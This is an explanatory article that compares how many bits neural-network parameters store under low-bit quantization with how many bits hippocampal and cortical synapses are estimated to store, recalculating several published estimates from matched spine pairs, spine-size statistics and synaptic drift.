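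Another experiment shows more clearly that the three-valued format had unused capacity. Paudel and Sheshappanavar gave networks of the same size facts about only a third as many people, which amounted to about 0.76 bits per parameter. A 16-bit network learned almost all of them, storing 0.72 bits per parameter. A three-valued network stored only about 0.36, or roughly half the facts, although all of them would have fitted within its 1.9-bit ceiling. Tripling its training raised this to just 0.39.

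The counting limit doesn't show whether this network design was unable to store the facts with three-valued weights or training failed to find values that would have worked. Theory offers some support for the second possibility. For a perceptron with two-valued weights, certain kinds of algorithm can't reliably find isolated solutions even when they exist. But that result concerns a much simpler network and task, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar have no explanation for the remaining gap.

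A network with one-bit weights can't store 2 bits per parameter, because each weight can hold at most 1. A weight with three possible values can hold at most about 1.58 bits, which is less than most of the capacities measured at 16 bits. But the three-valued networks stopped learning at 0.41 bits per parameter, well below that limit, so the figure is a result for this training method rather than a maximum for the format.

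### More parameters or more bits

A network that stores less in each parameter can still store as much overall, because smaller parameters leave room for more of them. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models that each needed about 7.8 gigabytes for their weights. The first had 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, the second 12 billion at 4 bits and the third 31 billion at 1 bit. All three were trained on the same amount of text, with rounding built into training where needed.

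Both low-precision models beat the 16-bit model on all 12 tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the scores were 33% at 16 bits, 51% at 4 bits and 52% at 1 bit. The 4-bit model had the highest score on school mathematics problems, 49% compared with 45% for the 1-bit model.

These tests don't measure stored bits, and the larger models also do more arithmetic for each word. Still, the capacities in Paudel and Sheshappanavar's small networks suggest storage could be part of the reason. If those capacities applied at this scale, and one-bit weights stored as much as three-valued ones, the models would hold about 7, 15 and 13 billion bits of facts respectively.

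Maskey and colleagues also trained smaller models at several bit-widths and fitted a formula for how much each parameter contributes to predicting text:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−b/γ))

Here N is the number of parameters, b is the bit-width including scale factors, and γ is a constant, about 3.7 for evenly spaced levels. By this formula, a three-valued weight counts as 0.39 of a full-precision weight, a 3-bit weight as 0.56, a 4-bit weight as 0.67 and an 8-bit weight as 0.89. For comparison, Paudel and Sheshappanavar's networks stored 0.24, 0.52, 0.71 and 0.98 times as many facts as at 16 bits with the better schedule. The two sets of numbers measure different things, but in both, the first few bits matter far more than the rest.

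### Precision that calculation needs

Extra bits of precision can be useful even if they store no facts. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) examines how precisely a transformer has to calculate to check whether two binary strings are identical. For any precision of p bits, the paper gives a version of this task that a one-layer transformer can solve with p-bit arithmetic but not with p − 1 bits, whatever its weights.

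Their proof covers the precision of every step in the calculation, whereas Paudel and Sheshappanavar rounded only the weights and left the temporary signals at 16 bits. The proof also applies to only one layer, and its results are somewhat weaker for numbers without a fixed decimal point. But it shows why an engineer might need more precision than the stored facts require. The engineer can use the bit-width of the weights to work out the most a network could store, but not how much it does store or how precisely it needs to calculate.

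## Measuring synapse sizes in matched pairs: about four to five bits

A synapse has no bit-width, so neuroscientists have to estimate its precision from brain tissue. They look for pairs of synapses that should have the same strength and measure how much the two differ in size. The smaller the difference, the more distinct sizes the brain could in principle use to store information.

### Two synapses with the same history

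Bartol and colleagues found such synapses in CA1, a region of the rat hippocampus. They used electron-microscope images of thin slices to build a three-dimensional computer model of a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of tissue containing 449 synapses. The block's edges cut through 142 of them, and another 20 were directly on the shaft of a dendrite, which left 287 complete spines to measure. Two people each marked out every spine head twice, with a typical error of about 1%.

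An axon sometimes makes two synapses on the same dendrite, a few micrometres apart. Both receive the same incoming spikes, and the dendrite's activity is much the same at both. If activity determines a synapse's strength, the two should end up the same size. The block contained 10 usable pairs, and tissue from two other rats added 7.

The paired spine heads were similar in volume. The researchers calculated each pair's coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean, and found a median of 0.083. The larger head in a typical pair therefore had 12% or 18% more volume than the smaller one, depending on which of the two common standard deviation formulas they used. Pairs of small heads matched as closely as pairs of large ones.

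Spines that shared an axon but were on different dendrites had a median CV of 0.39 and were no more alike than spines picked at random. Bartol and colleagues calculated that 17 random pairs would match as closely as the 17 matched pairs only about once in 5,000 tries.

Shared history may not be the only reason for the match. In 8 of the 17 pairs, both spines received input from the same swelling of the axon, and sharing its supply of neurotransmitter might also make them more alike. Bartol and colleagues excluded an unusual group of three spines because all three shared one swelling. The middle spine was larger than its neighbours, and they suggested it might have had better access to the neurotransmitter.

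### From a small mismatch to 26 levels

To turn the CV into a number of levels, Bartol and colleagues assumed that the brain aims for a certain size and misses by a random amount, so that the actual sizes form a bell curve around the target. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The standard deviation of each bell curve is 0.083 times its mean.
2. The levels must be far enough apart that 69% of the spines meant for one level end up within that level's own interval. In a bell curve, 69% of values lie within z = 1.015 standard deviations of the mean.
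3. Each interval therefore extends 1.015 standard deviations on either side, so each level is 1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015, or 1.169, times the size of the one below.
4. The largest paired spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The number of steps of this size that fit into a 60-fold range is

N = ln 60 / ln(1 + 2 × CV × z) = 4.094 / 0.1557 ≈ 26.3

The base-2 logarithm of 26.3 is 4.7, which gives the published figure of 4.7 bits per synapse.

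The next table shows how the answer changes as one input changes. Bartol and colleagues reported the results for 69% and 76%, and the others follow from their formula.

| Input changed | Levels | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 4.7 |
| Size range of 120 instead of 60 | 30.7 | 4.9 |
| Size range of 30 | 21.8 | 4.4 |
| CV of 0.042, half the measured value | 50.6 | 5.7 |
| CV of 0.166, twice the measured value | 14.1 | 3.8 |
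| 76% of spines within their own interval | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| 95% of spines within their own interval | 14.5 | 3.9 |

The size range has little effect on the estimate because the formula takes its logarithm, and converting levels to bits takes a second logarithm. The CV has a much larger effect, since halving it adds almost one bit. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how closely 17 pairs of spines matched in size.

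The 69% criterion is a convention from psychophysics, the study of how well people detect faint signals. If levels had to be identified correctly 95% of the time, the count for the same tissue would be only 14 or 15.

### Sorting spines into 24 bins

The same group later replaced this method with one that needs no such percentage. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the CA1 block using its 10 pairs, which had a median CV of 0.12.

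They sorted 288 spine heads from smallest to largest. The first bin held the smallest head and every other head close enough in size that the CV of the two was below 0.12. The smallest remaining head started the next bin, and so on. The largest head in a bin could be up to about 19% larger than the smallest.

This produced 24 bins. The largest of the 288 heads had 163 times the volume of the smallest, a range that could fit about 30 bins of this width end to end. The method produced fewer because it skips gaps with no spines.

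Samavat and colleagues then calculated the entropy of the bins, using the share of spines in each one as its probability:

- The entropy was 4.1 bits, with a standard error of 0.39. Seventeen equally full bins would have the same entropy.
- If all 24 bins had been equally full, the entropy would have been log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits, with a standard error of 0.37.
- The number of bins had a standard error of 5.4, and the median CV had a standard error of 0.046.

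They describe 4.1 bits as a lower bound on a synapse's storage capacity and 4.59 as an upper bound.

Samavat and colleagues prefer this method to the earlier one for several reasons. It leaves out empty parts of the size range, where the 2015 formula counted levels that no spine occupied. It finds the range from every spine in the block, not just the paired ones used in 2015. It also shows how often each size occurs, so researchers can see whether a treatment or disease changes how synapse sizes are distributed across the available range.

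The new method is also less sensitive to unusually large spines. When Samavat and colleagues added one very large spine from an older dataset, the number of bins rose only from 24 to 25, while the 2015 method gave 39 levels instead of 26. Only part of the increase from 26 to 39 comes from the added spine, because the 2015 formula gives about 33 levels for the 163-fold range of the full block even without that spine. The increase is also smaller in bits, from 4.7 to 5.3.

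The bin width of one median CV is still a choice, although Samavat and colleagues also say that their method has no free parameters. The method does avoid choosing a percentage, but bins twice as wide would lower the entropy by about one bit.

The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), a press release about the study, quotes its senior author, Terrence Sejnowski, as saying that the brain can store 10 times more information than researchers had thought. The study's figures don't show a tenfold increase. The 2015 estimate from the same block was 4.7 bits, slightly more than the new estimate of 4.1 bits. Even a synapse that can only be on or off stores up to 1 bit, so the new estimate is only about four times that maximum. The number of levels increases twelvefold, from 2 to 24, but information grows with the logarithm of that number.

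Other methods give lower figures. For example, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* estimates 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus and attributes the lower figure to its different method.

### Subtracting the noise

The 4.1 bits of entropy come partly from differences in the synapses' histories and partly from random error in setting their sizes. Estimating the stored information requires subtracting the error's contribution. Samavat and colleagues use the error to set the bin width, but they don't subtract its contribution from the entropy.

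Suppose the brain uses all 26 of Bartol and colleagues' levels equally often, and an observer assigns each spine to the nearest level. The observer is right about 69% of the time, and nearly all the mistakes are off by one level. On average, this leaves about 1.2 bits of uncertainty about the intended level, so the observer recovers about 3.5 of the 4.7 bits.

Even 3.5 bits is too high, because real synapses don't use all sizes equally often and the median CV understates the noise. In a bell curve, the median size of an error is only about two-thirds of the standard deviation.

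The following calculation corrects for both problems. It does not come from any of these papers, but it uses their published figures. It makes three assumptions:

- The logarithms of spine volumes form a bell curve.
- A synapse's history sets a target size, which is the same for both synapses in a pair.
- Each spine misses its target by an independent random error. On a logarithmic scale, these errors form a bell curve with the same standard deviation at every size.

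The third assumption fits the finding that small and large pairs match equally well. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The volumes of all the spine heads in the CA1 block have a CV of 1.045. The standard deviation of their logarithms is therefore √ln(1 + 1.045²), or 0.859. This is the total variation, including the noise.
2. With the formula that Samavat and colleagues use, a pair's CV is about as large as one typical error. A median of 0.12 therefore means that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.12 / 0.6745, or 0.178.
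3. For bell curves, the mutual information between the target and the actual size is the base-2 logarithm of the total standard deviation divided by that of the noise. This gives log₂(0.859 / 0.178), or about 2.3 bits.

The uncertainty is large because the noise estimate comes from only 10 pairs. Moving the median CV up or down by one standard error gives a range of about 1.8 to 3.0 bits.

Bartol and colleagues' lower CV of 0.083 would give 2.8 bits by the same steps. However, the two studies probably found the same amount of noise and calculated it differently. Samavat and colleagues use a formula in which the standard deviation of a pair is the difference between the two volumes divided by √2. The other common formula divides the difference by 2, so it gives a result 1.41 times smaller. Bartol and colleagues don't say which formula they used, but there are two reasons to think it was the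 second:

- Multiplying 0.083 by 1.41 gives 0.117, which is close to 0.12.
- For spines paired at random, the bell-curve model predicts a median CV of 0.39 with the second formula and 0.55 with the first. Bartol and colleagues reported 0.39 for spines on different dendrites, which were no more alike than random pairs.

Once the calculation allows for the second formula, a CV of 0.083 also gives 2.3 bits.

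Another check uses only Bartol and colleagues' figures. On a logarithmic scale, spines on different dendrites typically differed nearly five times as much as the two spines in a matched pair. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is again about 2.3. This result hardly depends on the formula, because both CVs come from the same study.

The corrected noise also lowers the number of levels. With a standard deviation of 0.17 instead of 0.083, only about 35% of spines would fall within their own interval, half the intended 69%. Keeping the share at 69% allows 13 or 14 levels, or 3.8 bits, before subtracting any information lost to noise.

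The uneven distribution of synapse sizes explains only part of the low result. Even if target sizes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across the 163-fold range, the same noise would limit the information to about 2.9 bits.

Samavat and colleagues call 4.1 bits a lower bound for a different reason. A synapse may also store information in its chemistry or internal structure, which spine head volume doesn't capture. They also suggest that better measures of strength could reveal a closer match between paired synapses. Either could raise the estimate. But for the 24 bins, 4.1 bits is an upper limit, because mutual information can't exceed entropy.

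### Pairs that match no better than chance

The binning method would give about 2 bits even if spine sizes contained no information about a shared history. The bin width is based on the typical difference within a pair, so in the bell-curve model it is always slightly less than one standard deviation of the noise. Noise alone then spreads spines with the same target over several bins, which adds about 2.2 bits to the entropy whether the noise is large or small.

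In CA1, the model predicts a total entropy of 4.4 bits, so about half of it is noise. If paired spines were no more alike than random ones, all of the entropy would be noise, but the method would still give about 2.2 bits.

*Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) reports measurements that come close to this case, from another part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus. They were made after long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength that follows intense stimulation. Researchers often use it as a model of learning.

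The researchers implanted electrodes in two rats and stimulated a pathway into the dentate gyrus on one side of the brain, using the other side as a control. Thirty minutes later, the response on the stimulated side had grown by an average of 41%. That side had more small spine heads and more large ones than the control side, but the total synapse area per micrometre of dendrite was about the same, so the growth of some spines seems to have offset the shrinkage of others.

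Bromer and colleagues then applied the 2015 formula:

| | Control side | Stimulated side |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 10 | 8 |
| Median CV of matched pairs | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Median CV of random pairs | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Largest head divided by smallest | 73 | 236 |
| Levels | 6.5 | 12.9 |
| Bits | 2.7 | 3.7 |

On the control side, spines in matched pairs differed in size as much as spines paired at random. Their sizes therefore provide no evidence of a shared history, but the formula still gives 2.7 bits.

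The evidence that stimulation added one bit is weak. About a third of the increase comes from the wider range of sizes, which depends only on the largest and smallest spines in each sample. The rest comes from the lower CV, but the two sides' CVs did not differ significantly (P = 0.42).

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, applied the binning method to the same tissue and added two rats examined two hours after stimulation. For the tissue from the first two rats, they report CVs of 0.65 and 0.37 instead of 0.46 and 0.26. The two formulas for the standard deviation would produce exactly these differences.

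The last column of the next table repeats the mutual-information calculation with their figures for the dentate gyrus. The table also includes the CA1 results for comparison.

| Synapses | Matched pairs | Median CV | Bins | Entropy of bins (bits) | Estimated mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA1 | 10 | 0.12 | 24 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Dentate gyrus, control at 30 minutes | 10 | 0.65 | 5 | 2.0 | 0 |
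| Dentate gyrus, 30 minutes after stimulation | 8 | 0.37 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Dentate gyrus, control at 2 hours | 18 | 0.56 | 6 | 2.05 | 0 |
| Dentate gyrus, 2 hours after stimulation | 10 | 0.42 | 8 | 2.74 | 0.7 |

Both control groups have an entropy close to the 2.2 bits that the model predicts from noise alone. After stimulation, the estimated mutual information rises to around 1 bit, but this too is uncertain. At 30 minutes, varying the CV by one standard error gives a range of about 0.5 to 1.9 bits.

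The results also differed between animals. In one of the two rats examined at 30 minutes, the entropy was 1.97 bits on the control side and 3.1 on the stimulated side. In the other, it was 1.77 on the control side and only 1.93 on the stimulated side, where the paired spines also matched slightly less well. At two hours, the entropy was higher on the stimulated side in both rats, by 0.5 bits in one and 1.0 in the other. Across all four conditions, the CVs again did not differ significantly (P = 0.16).

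An estimate of zero bits means that paired synapses in the dentate gyrus show no detectable trace of a shared history, not that they store nothing. There are two possible explanations for the lack of a trace.

The sizes may be very noisy. *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling* (Dvorkin and Ziv, 2016) points out that synapses often change even without activity. Alternatively, the paired synapses may not have had the same history. Bromer and colleagues note that the main cells of the dentate gyrus fire rarely and their spikes travel poorly back into the dendrites, so two synapses on the same dendrite may have had different local activity.

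If so, some of the difference between paired spines is stored information, which both the published methods and the recalculation treat as noise. The same could be true in CA1, although the pairs there match closely, which limits how much information their differences could hold. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know each synapse's history, which they can't determine from preserved tissue.

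In their study of potentiation, Samavat and colleagues argue that each synapse probably stores more than the 1 bit of a simple on/off switch. Work on the mouse visual cortex had found that synapse sizes formed two broad peaks, which suggested that learning switches synapses between two states. Samavat and colleagues reply that paired synapses within each peak were still highly correlated in size.

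For CA1, the recalculation supports their view that synapses are more than on-off switches, since even the low end of its range, 1.8 bits, exceeds the one bit a switch can store. For the dentate gyrus, the estimates of 0.7 and 1.1 bits are too uncertain to rule out a switch.

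## Other evidence on synapses: population statistics, fluctuation and unreliable signalling

The highest estimates from matched pairs come from 10 to 17 pairs of synapses in one region of the rat brain, CA1. Other researchers have measured far more synapses, compared more species or watched living synapses for days. In most of their data, paired synapses are much less alike than those in CA1.

### Spine sizes across species

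In *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, Karbowski and Urban estimated information without measuring any pairs. They collected published spine sizes from eight kinds of mammal, from echidnas to humans, and took the noise from a theory of how spines hold their shape. Filaments of a protein called actin support each spine, and the protein's units, each 7 nanometres long, constantly join and leave the filaments. Karbowski and Urban assumed that the number of units across a spine head varies at random, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average number. For the rat hippocampus, the calculation goes as follows:

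1. A spine of average volume (0.062 cubic micrometres) is about 0.49 micrometres across, the length of 70 actin units.
2. The standard deviation is √70, or about 8.4 units, which is 12% of the diameter.
3. Volume depends on the cube of the diameter, so the volume varies by about three times as much, or 36%. That is 0.022 cubic micrometres.
4. Dividing the full range of spine volumes into bins of this width gives an entropy of about 2.8 bits, the same as seven equally full bins.

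Volumes and surface areas typically gave 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across the cortex and hippocampus, or 4 to 10 distinguishable sizes. Karbowski and Urban had only the mean and standard deviation for most tissues, so they had to assume a shape for the distribution. The table compares two of the shapes they tried.

| Spines | Volume, mean ± standard deviation (cubic micrometres) | Entropy with a log-normal curve (bits) | Entropy with a gamma curve (bits) |
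|---|---|---|---|
| Rat hippocampus | 0.062 ± 0.080 | 2.79 | 2.75 |
| Mouse hippocampus | 0.076 ± 0.082 | 2.82 | 2.95 |
| Human cingulate cortex, age 40 | 0.301 ± 0.245 | 3.04 | 3.23 |
| Young macaque prefrontal cortex | 0.106 ± 0.660 | 1.93 | −43.1 |
| Rat cerebellum | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |

The −43 bits is a mathematical artifact, because the gamma curve fits badly when the standard deviation is much larger than the mean. The result for the cerebellum is low because its spines are all nearly the same size.

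If CA1 spines varied by 36%, matched pairs would have a median CV of about 0.24, twice the 0.12 that Samavat and colleagues measured. Halving the noise would add one bit, raising the estimate from 2.8 to 3.8 bits, close to their 4.1. The gap between the two estimates therefore comes mainly from the different noise values, not from how widely spine sizes vary.

Both figures still include noise. Subtracting the noise as in the previous section, but using the actin-based estimate, would leave about 1.5 of the 2.8 bits.

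Karbowski and Urban also found that the entropy of spine sizes was usually 90% to 100% of the maximum possible for the same average size. They suggest that the brain adjusts spine sizes to store as much information as it can. But random sizes would also have high entropy, just as random numbers in a weight file have nearly as much entropy as trained weights.

Other results in the same paper show why entropy is a poor measure of stored information. In the human hippocampus, the entropy of spine head diameter was 3.6 bits at 5 months and 3.7 bits at 71 years, although an adult has learned far more than an infant. Spine length had the highest entropy, at 4 to 5 bits. Yet Bartol and colleagues found that a spine's neck length was unrelated to its head volume and matched poorly within pairs.

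There is also evidence that spines can vary widely in size without learning. *Skewed distribution of spines is independent of presynaptic transmitter release* reports that the typical pattern of many small spines and a few large ones appears even without neurotransmitter release or activity-driven changes in synaptic strength.

### Two sizes in the visual cortex

Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, looked for matched pairs in a much larger block of mouse visual cortex, measuring 250 × 140 × 90 micrometres. They could trace many axons back to their cell bodies, which let them study connections between neurons of a single type. They chose 334 pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, from one layer. These cells made 1,960 synapses with one another. In 160 cases, one cell made exactly two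 synapses on another.

The spine volumes formed two overlapping groups. About 77% of the spines belonged to a group centred on 0.04 cubic micrometres, and the rest to one centred on 0.17. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore modelled the size of each spine as a combination of a two-state part, which makes it small or large, and a graded part, which moves it away from the centre of its group.

The two-state part was correlated within pairs. Both spines were small in 49% of pairs and both were large in 33%. The other 18% had one of each, compared with about 49% expected if the states were independent. The graded part typically made a spine larger or smaller than the centre of its group by a factor of 1.7, but it was not significantly correlated within pairs.

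The match wasn't due to neighbouring synapses affecting each other. The two synapses in a pair were typically 46 micrometres apart and could be on different branches. Their states were more strongly correlated in the more distant half of the pairs (0.75) than in the closer half (0.53). Synapses that shared only the sending cell or only the receiving cell showed no match.

Paired synapses have the activity of the same two cells in common. If that activity sets only whether a spine is small or large, it can store at most one bit in the spine's size. The actual amount is lower because the states don't always match. A rough estimate, which is not from the paper, assumes that the shared activity sets a target state and that each synapse misses it independently, with the same probability either way:

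- In these pairs, 58% of the spines were small and 42% large, which gives an entropy of 0.98 bits.
- If each synapse misses its target about 10% of the time, the two will disagree in about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of pairs, as observed.
- A 10% error rate leaves about 0.46 bits of uncertainty.
- The state therefore carries about 0.98 − 0.46, or 0.5 bits, of information about the target.

Someone who could see only the size would recover slightly less, because the two groups overlap.

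This estimate covers only what the activity of the whole cells stores, so a synapse could hold more. The graded part might reflect activity confined to one branch of a dendrite, which two distant synapses wouldn't share. Dorkenwald and colleagues think much of it comes from spontaneous fluctuation, but their images show only one moment and can't settle the question.

It is also unclear whether the two groups represent a physical switch. A model with two peaks fitted the paired synapses only modestly better than a model with one (P = 0.04). The peaks could also arise if learning pushed synapses of continuously variable strength towards an upper or lower limit. Dorkenwald and colleagues consider a switch somewhat more likely, because this kind of learning would not easily explain why the paired synapses' states match so well while the graded parts don't match at all.

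In Dorkenwald and colleagues' analysis, the correlation between the sizes of paired synapses disappeared once they allowed for the two states. This conflicts with Samavat and colleagues' argument that paired synapses within each peak are still highly correlated in size.

Differences between neuron types may explain part of the disagreement with CA1. When Dorkenwald and colleagues included axons from cells outside their block, whose types they didn't know, they no longer found two peaks or strong correlations. They suggest that each combination of cell types has its own distribution of synapse sizes, and that mixing these distributions hides the pattern. Results also differ between brain regions, even within the hippocampus, where paired synapses match closely in CA1 but not in the dentate gyrus. The synapses in each CA1 pair were also only a few micrometres apart on the same dendrite, so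 they shared local conditions that many of the cortical pairs did not.

### How much activity explains

Dvorkin and Ziv tracked living synapses rather than examining preserved tissue. They grew rat cortical neurons in dishes, tagged a protein on the receiving side of each synapse so that its brightness indicated the synapse's size, and took images every 30 to 60 minutes for two days. Over that time, the difference between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean size.

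If activity controlled these changes, two synapses made by the same axon on the same dendrite should have grown and shrunk together. The average correlation between their changes was only 0.34. For synapses from different axons, the lowest average in any experiment was 0.06.

Measurement error lowers such correlations, so Dvorkin and Ziv tested how well their equipment could detect a perfect match. They varied the brightness of the laser to make many synapses appear to change together, and measured a correlation of 0.78. Dividing by this maximum gives the share of the change due to each cause:

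- **Activity specific to the synapse's axon:** (0.34 − 0.06) / 0.78 = 36%
- **Processes that affect the whole cell or dendrite:** 0.06 / 0.78 = 8%
- **Spontaneous change at each synapse:** (0.78 − 0.34) / 0.78 = 56%

Dvorkin and Ziv round these figures to 40%, 10% and 50%. The calculation assumes that the shared axon affects both synapses only through its activity. If it also affects them in other ways, such as through a shared supply of molecules, activity's true share is lower.

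Experiments with other methods give similar results. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, compiled studies that either blocked activity or compared paired synapses. In these studies, about 50% to 77% of the change or variation was independent of activity or learning. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because some measure how existing synapses grow or shrink and others measure how synapses appear and disappear.

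Neurons in a dish also lack the chemical signals that can make learning more effective in a living brain. Dvorkin and Ziv checked their result against 124 pairs of synapses in preserved mouse cortex. The sizes of the paired synapses had a correlation of 0.23, the same as in their cultures.

Correlations make it possible to compare these pairs with the others. In the bell-curve model for CA1, let s be the share of the variation in size that comes from the target the two synapses have in common. The correlation between them is an estimate of s, and the information that one synapse's size carries about the target is

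I = −½ log₂(1 − s)

| Synapses | Pairs | Share of variation in common | Estimated information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat CA1, spine volume | 10 | 96% | 2.3 |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cell type, spine volume | 160 | 42% | 0.4 |
| Mouse cortex, mixed cell types, spine volume | 124 | 34% | 0.3 |
| Mouse cortex, mixed cell types, area of the receiving structure | 124 | 23% | 0.2 |
| Rat cortical cultures, brightness of tagged protein | 40 | 23% | 0.2 |

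The values in the last column don't come from the papers, and the bottom three are especially rough because the correlations may not use logarithms of size. But every estimate outside CA1 is below half a bit. The visual cortex estimate is close to the separate one from the two-state model.

The CA1 estimate may be too high because it relies on a median, which a few badly matched pairs hardly affect. The volumes in a typical pair differed by 12% or 18%, but Dvorkin and Ziv report an average difference of about a factor of two across Bartol and colleagues' 17 pairs. If both figures are right, the worse-matched half of the pairs must differ by nearly a factor of three on average, and the noise would have more extreme values than a normal distribution would.

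### What drift does to memory

Loewenstein, Kuras and Rumpel (2011) found that spine sizes changed substantially and spontaneously over days to months, and that larger spines changed by larger amounts. A simple model of these changes produced a log-normal distribution of spine sizes, the same shape anatomists often find in preserved tissue.

Random changes in proportion to a spine's size can produce a wide range of sizes. If identical spines each grew or shrank at random by about 20% a day, the standard deviation of their sizes on a logarithmic scale would be 0.2 × √20, or 0.89, after 20 days. The standard deviation for the population of CA1 spines is 0.86 on the same scale, so 20 days of random change would produce as much variation without any learning.

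The sizes of real spines don't keep spreading out in this way. *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* reports that large synapses tended to shrink and small ones to grow, which kept the distribution of sizes steady while individual synapses changed. Blocking network activity did not stop the changes.

Drift mainly affects how long stored information lasts. The mismatch between paired synapses already includes the drift that has built up so far, so subtracting drift from the bit count would count it twice. But measuring a pair today can't show how much of its information will remain next month.

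For example, suppose a CA1 spine's size now holds 2.3 bits about its target. Over several weeks, drift adds random changes with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, enough to make a typical spine 50% larger or a third smaller. Combined with the original noise, that gives a standard deviation of 0.44. If the overall range of sizes stays the same, the information falls to log₂(0.86 / 0.44), or about 1 bit. Measuring the spines before and after the drift would give the same entropy.

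Spine size can therefore store a memory, but it is an unreliable record unless something maintains it. To study how a brain could maintain such a record, Raman and O'Leary simulated an artificial network whose weights drifted while a corrective process adjusted them to preserve what the network had learned. Errors were lowest when the corrections were smaller than the drift. Individual weights kept changing while the network's performance stayed steady, because many combinations of weights produced the same behaviour.

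Raman and O'Leary also showed mathematically, under fairly general assumptions, that the best rate of correction is no higher than the rate of drift. A memory can therefore survive even if a large share of synaptic change is spontaneous and synapses don't keep their exact sizes. This result doesn't prove that the brain uses this method.

A memory may also be spread over so many synapses that random changes in each one matter little. Dvorkin and Ziv cite an estimate that a mouse uses about 410,000 synapses to learn a new motor skill. *Stable memory with unstable synapses* describes a model network that could still recall a stored pattern from a partial cue after its synapses had fluctuated. In both cases, the memory depends on the combined effect of many synapses, so a large part of the variation in a single synapse's size may not affect it.

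### From size to strength

All these estimates use size as a proxy for strength. Holler, Köstinger and colleagues tested the relationship directly in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021). They recorded signals between connected pyramidal cells in slices of mouse cortex, then used electron microscopy to measure the synapses between the same cells. On average, a synapse's strength was roughly proportional to its size.

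This is good evidence that size is a useful measure of average strength. But any difference in strength between synapses of the same size adds noise, so the receiving neuron can't recover all the information in the size.

Size can also be a misleading measure of strength soon after a synapse changes. Dvorkin and Ziv note that after strong stimulation, a spine can grow before the structure that holds its receptors, which takes two to three hours to catch up. The 30-minute measurements of potentiation in the dentate gyrus fall within this period, so they may not reflect the synapses' lasting strength.

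A synapse's strength also depends on the sending side. *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* examined a major input to CA1 and found that, at a low calcium concentration, differences in the probability of releasing neurotransmitter accounted for 85% of the variation in the sending side's strength.

Holler and colleagues found that each synapse had, on average, at least 2.7 sites where it could release neurotransmitter. Many researchers had assumed that a synapse could release only one packet at a time. Kevan Martin, who worked on the study, said in a University of Zurich news release that the storage capacity of the cortex therefore seems much greater than people had believed. Extra release sites let a synapse send a more graded or reliable signal, but they don't by themselves increase the number of bits it stores. That number depends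 on how precisely the brain can set and maintain the synapse's strength.

### Setting a strength and reading it

A synapse often fails to release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, so two synapses on the same axon receive the same spikes but release neurotransmitter at different times. This makes the close match between paired CA1 spines surprising. Bartol and colleagues calculated how long each synapse would have to average its activity for the two averages to match as closely as the spines did.

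Suppose n spikes arrive and each has a probability p of causing a release. The average number of releases is np, with a variance of np(1 − p), which gives

CV = √[(1 − p) / (np)]

The number of spikes needed for a given CV is therefore

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

A release probability of 0.1 and a CV of 0.083 give 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.083²), or about 1,306 spikes. The table shows how long that many spikes take to arrive.

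| Release probability | Spikes needed | Time at 1 spike per second | Time at 25 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 22 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 0.2 | 581 | 10 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 0.5 | 145 | 2.4 minutes | 6 seconds |

Doubling the precision takes four times as many spikes. If the noise in CA1 is 0.17, as the recalculation in the previous section suggests, about 310 spikes are enough, or five minutes at one spike per second.

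Bartol and colleagues describe their times as lower bounds because synapses have other sources of noise, such as the small number of receptors that open at once. Bursts of spikes complicate the estimate because they temporarily make some synapses more likely to release neurotransmitter and others less likely.

Averaging over minutes is plausible when a synapse's strength is being set. The enzyme CaMKII, which helps trigger lasting changes in spines, can add up calcium signals over minutes to hours. Storing a memory could reasonably take 20 minutes, since the memory may last for years.

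Reading a strength is a different problem, because a neuron usually has to respond within a fraction of a second. Suppose a synapse is equally likely to have a release probability of 0.1 or 0.2, and the receiving neuron has to find out which. The synapse stores one bit, but the neuron sees only whether a release occurs:

- Averaged over the two possibilities, the chance of a release is 0.15, so the outcome of one spike has an entropy of 0.610 bits.
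- Even if the release probability were known, the outcome would still have an average uncertainty of 0.595 bits.
- One spike therefore provides only about 0.014 bits of information about the strength.

At that rate, the neuron would need at least 70 spikes to recover the one stored bit, even with perfect memory of every outcome. Distinguishing 26 levels would take far more spikes. It would help if stronger synapses also produced a larger response to each release, but a spike that causes no release would still reveal very little. An artificial network doesn't have this problem because it uses a parameter's full stored value in every multiplication.

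A neuron can reduce the noise by combining many synapses instead of waiting for many spikes. If 1,306 equally strong synapses with a release probability of 0.1 each receive one spike at the same moment, the total number of releases has a CV of 0.083, the same as for one synapse that receives 1,306 spikes. The neuron can therefore respond quickly and fairly precisely to the combined input. But, as in Barrett and van Rossum's model, the neuron receives only the total, which doesn't reveal the strength of each synapse.

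## What people and deployed models can be shown to remember

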